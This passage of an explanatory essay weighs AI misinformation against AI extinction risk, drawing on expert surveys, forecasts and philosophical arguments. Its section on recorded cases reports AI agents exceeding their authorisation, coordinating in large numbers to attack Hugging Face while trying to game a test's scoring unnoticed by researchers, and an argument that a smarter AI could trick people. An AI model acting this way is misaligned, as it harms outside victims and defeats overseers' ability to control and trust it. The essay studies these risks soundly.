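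It is less clear where effort achieves more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate the risks anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasoning in between. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts expected cost-effective precautions to lower every risk, but even with those precautions they gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The five included dangerous capabilities but not false information. This suggests misinformation responds better to effort. But the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so it doesn't show how well precautions would work against extinction.

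### A worked example

The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose AI misinformation does as much harm each year as 10,000 deaths, an invented figure that is high compared with the harm researchers have measured. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the $893 million in AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025 would be equivalent to about 70 deaths.

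If extinction killed all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the two risks would have the same expected loss at this yearly probability of extinction:

- 10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125, or 1.25 in a million

Any probability above the break-even level would make extinction the larger risk in expected deaths, and most forecasts are much higher. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on other questions, gave 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over 78 years, even the superforecasters' estimate comes to about 49 in a million per year, 39 times the break-even probability. Someone who thinks misinformation has the larger expected loss must believe that the superforecasters were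 far too pessimistic, or that misinformation does much more harm than 10,000 deaths a year.

### Why the example does not settle the matter

Nobody can measure the probability of extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year, but there is no comparable record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Years without a disaster also provide little evidence. Being 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below 1.25 in a million would require about 2.4 million years without an extinction (3 ÷ 0.00000125). Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy because they are based on neither a suitable record of past cases nor a tested theory.

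Very small probabilities cause another problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if humanity survives. If their lost lives count the same as deaths today, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction has the same expected toll as the 10,000 deaths in the example (10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹²). Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from one in a quadrillion, or from zero. A person who accepted this reasoning would have to give money to anyone who described an extinction threat, however implausible, as long as it involved enough people.

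This objection is strong against someone who says that any chance of extinction, however small, must come first, but much weaker against someone who thinks the chance is several percent. People buy fire insurance for smaller risks, and a 3 percent chance that everyone dies would matter a great deal even without counting future generations. The disagreement is then about whether 3 percent is a reasonable estimate.

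Where the next $10 million should go depends on how much good it would do, and even a correct estimate would not show that. Suppose, again with invented figures, that spending $10 million on preventing fraud and bad medical advice reduces misinformation's yearly harm by 1 percent, or the equivalent of 100 deaths. To do as much good, $10 million of safety research would have to lower the yearly risk of extinction by 1.25 in 100 million. If the risk is 49 in a million, that would cut it by only about one part in 3,900.

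Nobody could check whether research had reduced the risk of extinction, and the research could even raise that risk if it helped developers build more capable models sooner. A bank, by contrast, can warn a random half of its customers about cloned voices and compare how much the two halves lose. Comparing expected losses tends to favour spending on preventing extinction, but anyone who wants proof that the money worked will prefer to spend it on misinformation.

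### What AI researchers think

The largest recent survey to ask researchers about both dangers is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, shortly after Coxon's resignation had brought extinction into the news. The survey asked researchers how likely progress in AI was to lead to extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey, in which the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.

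By the end of 2024, researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment from AI had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent at least a 25 percent chance. Because these estimates cover both outcomes, they can't be read as the chance of extinction alone.

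The researchers were also asked how much various possibilities over the next thirty years concerned them. Here false information came out well ahead:

| Possibility | Researchers substantially or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| A powerful AI with badly chosen goals | 46% |
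| AI itself causes a catastrophe | 43% |

These answers are compatible with a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. A researcher who thinks deepfakes are certain and a takeover improbable can reasonably worry about deepfakes while thinking a takeover would be far worse. The researchers also disagreed on a remedy, with 34 percent preferring faster progress over the next five years, 34 percent slower progress, and 29 percent the current pace.

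The survey's most obvious weakness is its response rate. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10 percent answered. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. In the worst case, the researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance would make up less than 4 percent of those invited, if nobody who ignored the invitation shared their view.

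The truth is unlikely to be that extreme. The peer-reviewed article on the 2023 survey, co-written by Korzekwa of AI Impacts, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But researchers of the same age, country or specialism can still hold different views about extinction, which could affect who responds. A public event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter. Before the event, audience members gave a mean probability of 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023, though the question was slightly different.

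Critics also object to the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that four versions of the question produced similar answers in 2023. But all four asked about extinction or something close to it. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Portfolio.

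Small changes in wording had a large effect elsewhere in the 2024 survey. Researchers estimated an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is difficult to explain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the original paper on the 2023 survey, acknowledges that expertise in AI does not make someone an expert forecaster.

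The survey is still useful for judging the hype claim. Researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. Most respondents therefore had less to gain from a frontier developer's share price than its executives did. AI Impacts has published its own arguments that AI could end in disaster, so its choice of questions deserves some scrutiny, but the respondents supplied the numbers.

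### Wider panels of experts

The 272 experts in the Delphi study ranked the two risks more evenly. When asked for the three risks that concerned them most over five years, 22.1 percent included disinformation and influence, and 21.6 percent included dangerous capabilities. If everyone answered, the difference is about one person. The same share, 21.6 percent, chose the loss of a shared reality, meaning that people can no longer agree on basic facts. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent.

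The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a much broader group of more than 1,300 people and covers 33 risks, including war and extreme weather. Respondents rated the severity of each risk over two and ten years and named the one that concerned them most for 2026.

| Period | Misinformation and disinformation | Adverse outcomes of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5th | 8th |
| Next two years | 2nd | 30th |
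| Next ten years | 4th | 5th |

AI ranks eighth for 2026 but 30th over two years. The 2026 list counts how many people picked each risk as their single choice, and 4 percent was enough for eighth place. A small group of very worried people can therefore raise a risk on that list, even if most others rate it as minor.

The rankings are consistent with the idea that misinformation is the nearer danger and AI in general the more distant one. They are weak evidence about extinction, because "adverse outcomes of AI" also includes job losses and harm to national security. The misinformation category is broad too, since it includes lies that people write without AI. The rankings also don't measure the gaps between risks, so fourth and fifth place could be almost equal or far apart.

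For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio reviewed published research instead of polling people. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the report. The experts concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, although the systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. They also found that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely.

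A review like this is a better guide to evidence than a poll, because readers can look up the studies behind each conclusion. But this one gives no probability of extinction and does not rank the two dangers. A text that must satisfy so many advisers also tends to be worded cautiously. The review appeared in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its account of what AI agents had done was soon out of date.

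### Recorded cases and missing ones

Researchers dispute the total effect of the many recorded cases of AI misinformation. Courts have listed citations that AI invented, and police have records of fraudulent bank transfers, but no one has shown that AI-generated falsehoods changed a national election. Human extinction has not happened, and no one could study it if it did, so the argument for taking the risk seriously has to rely on theory and on smaller events that resemble parts of such a disaster.

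Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks this is a serious fault. She said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Her objection is strong against a prediction with no details or date, but weaker once the prediction is divided into steps. Researchers can test whether AI agents exceed their instructions, whether they cooperate in doing so, and whether their developers notice in time.

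Events in 2026 provided evidence on each of these. The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best documented. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Greek site Insider.gr, citing a Bloomberg article, reported that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know the attack was happening. Anthropic and OpenAI later disclosed other cases in which their agents had gone beyond what anyone had authorised.

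These incidents show that large numbers of capable agents can act outside their instructions and damage real organisations, and that a leading developer can fail to notice. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have called this risk hypothetical. The warning also no longer depends only on the word of people who sell AI, because the attack had an outside victim. However, METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's invitation, so the company controlled what they saw.

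But the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could game it. The incidents do not show that the agents were trying to harm anyone or to escape human control for good. People stopped them, nobody died, and the damage was to computer systems. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to keep acting against determined opposition and have enormous effects on the physical world.

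Scientists disagree about whether that is realistic. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that biological work involves so many delicate steps that failure is more likely. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, answered that a much more intelligent system could trick people into doing the physical work. Xing can point to decades of difficult drug research, but nobody can test Larsen's claim yet because the system it describes does not exist.

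How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they would be if AI were an ordinary technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 20 percent chance to the view that agents become harder to control as they become more capable, and 80 percent to the view that failures of control are bugs that engineers will fix. She thinks incidents like those of 2026 had a 90 percent chance of happening if the first view is right, and a 50 percent chance if the second is, since new software often misbehaves. The incidents should then raise her confidence in the first view from 20 to 31 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.58), but she should still think the second more likely.

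Some researchers in the industry were already far more worried than that. In September, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He knows more about the models than most outsiders do, but no incident so far comes close to establishing a probability that high.

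### Small harms that add up

Comparing the two dangers assumes that they are separate. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). She calls the familiar scenario, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity, a decisive risk. In what she calls an accumulative risk, many lesser harms weaken society until it cannot survive a shock that it once would have.

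In her example, manipulation and the loss of trust combine with insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights. None of these would destroy civilisation alone, but each failure makes the next one harder to deal with. People who no longer believe official information may ignore an emergency warning, and a government weakened by an economic crisis may be unable to restore electricity after a cyberattack.

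If she is right, work on misinformation also reduces existential risk, and there is less reason to argue over which deserves attention. In the worked example, if misinformation added 1.25 in a million to the yearly probability of extinction, that contribution alone would equal all the direct harm it does. But nobody can measure this probability either. Someone could claim an equally small contribution from unemployment or bad schools, and then almost every social problem would count as an existential risk.

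The argument therefore needs evidence that the damage builds up faster than people can repair it, and that at some point they lose the ability to repair it. Some forecasts make the first part plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. But Spain and South Korea returned to democracy after decades of dictatorship, so a forecast of democratic decline does not establish permanent loss unless AI would also make authoritarian governments much harder to remove.

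### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also connect present and future harms, but they are more confident that people will stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expected AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations and laws change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly, which would give people time to adapt. They did not mean that AI would be harmless or unimportant.

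They classed a catastrophe caused by a disobedient AI as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. Asteroid impacts are different because they have happened before and astronomers can estimate how often they occur. They were more concerned about inequality, concentrated power, and the decline of trust and a free press. Misinformation belongs on that list, even though their review of the 2024 elections found little sign that deepfakes had changed any outcome.

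The essay came out before the incidents of 2026, which only partly fit its theory. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training, and it later shelved a model that had failed its tests. An ordinary industry might respond to an accident the same way. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, which looks less like slow adaptation, although a company can buy a lot of AI without changing how it works. The number of agents involved also fits the theory poorly, because people had less time to react than they usually do when a machine fails.

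Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that poor supervision caused the July attack and better supervision can prevent another. Aviation became safe largely because engineers studied each crash. People who fear extinction doubt that learning from accidents will work for superintelligence, because the worst accident might leave no one alive to learn from it.

This disagreement leads to different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage and recover from whatever goes wrong, for example by strengthening computer security and reporting incidents. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few developers, because a society that depends on those few becomes more fragile when one of them fails. This is a good reason to allow open-weight models for people who expect AI to stay controllable, but people without that confidence see releasing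 such a model as an irreversible step.
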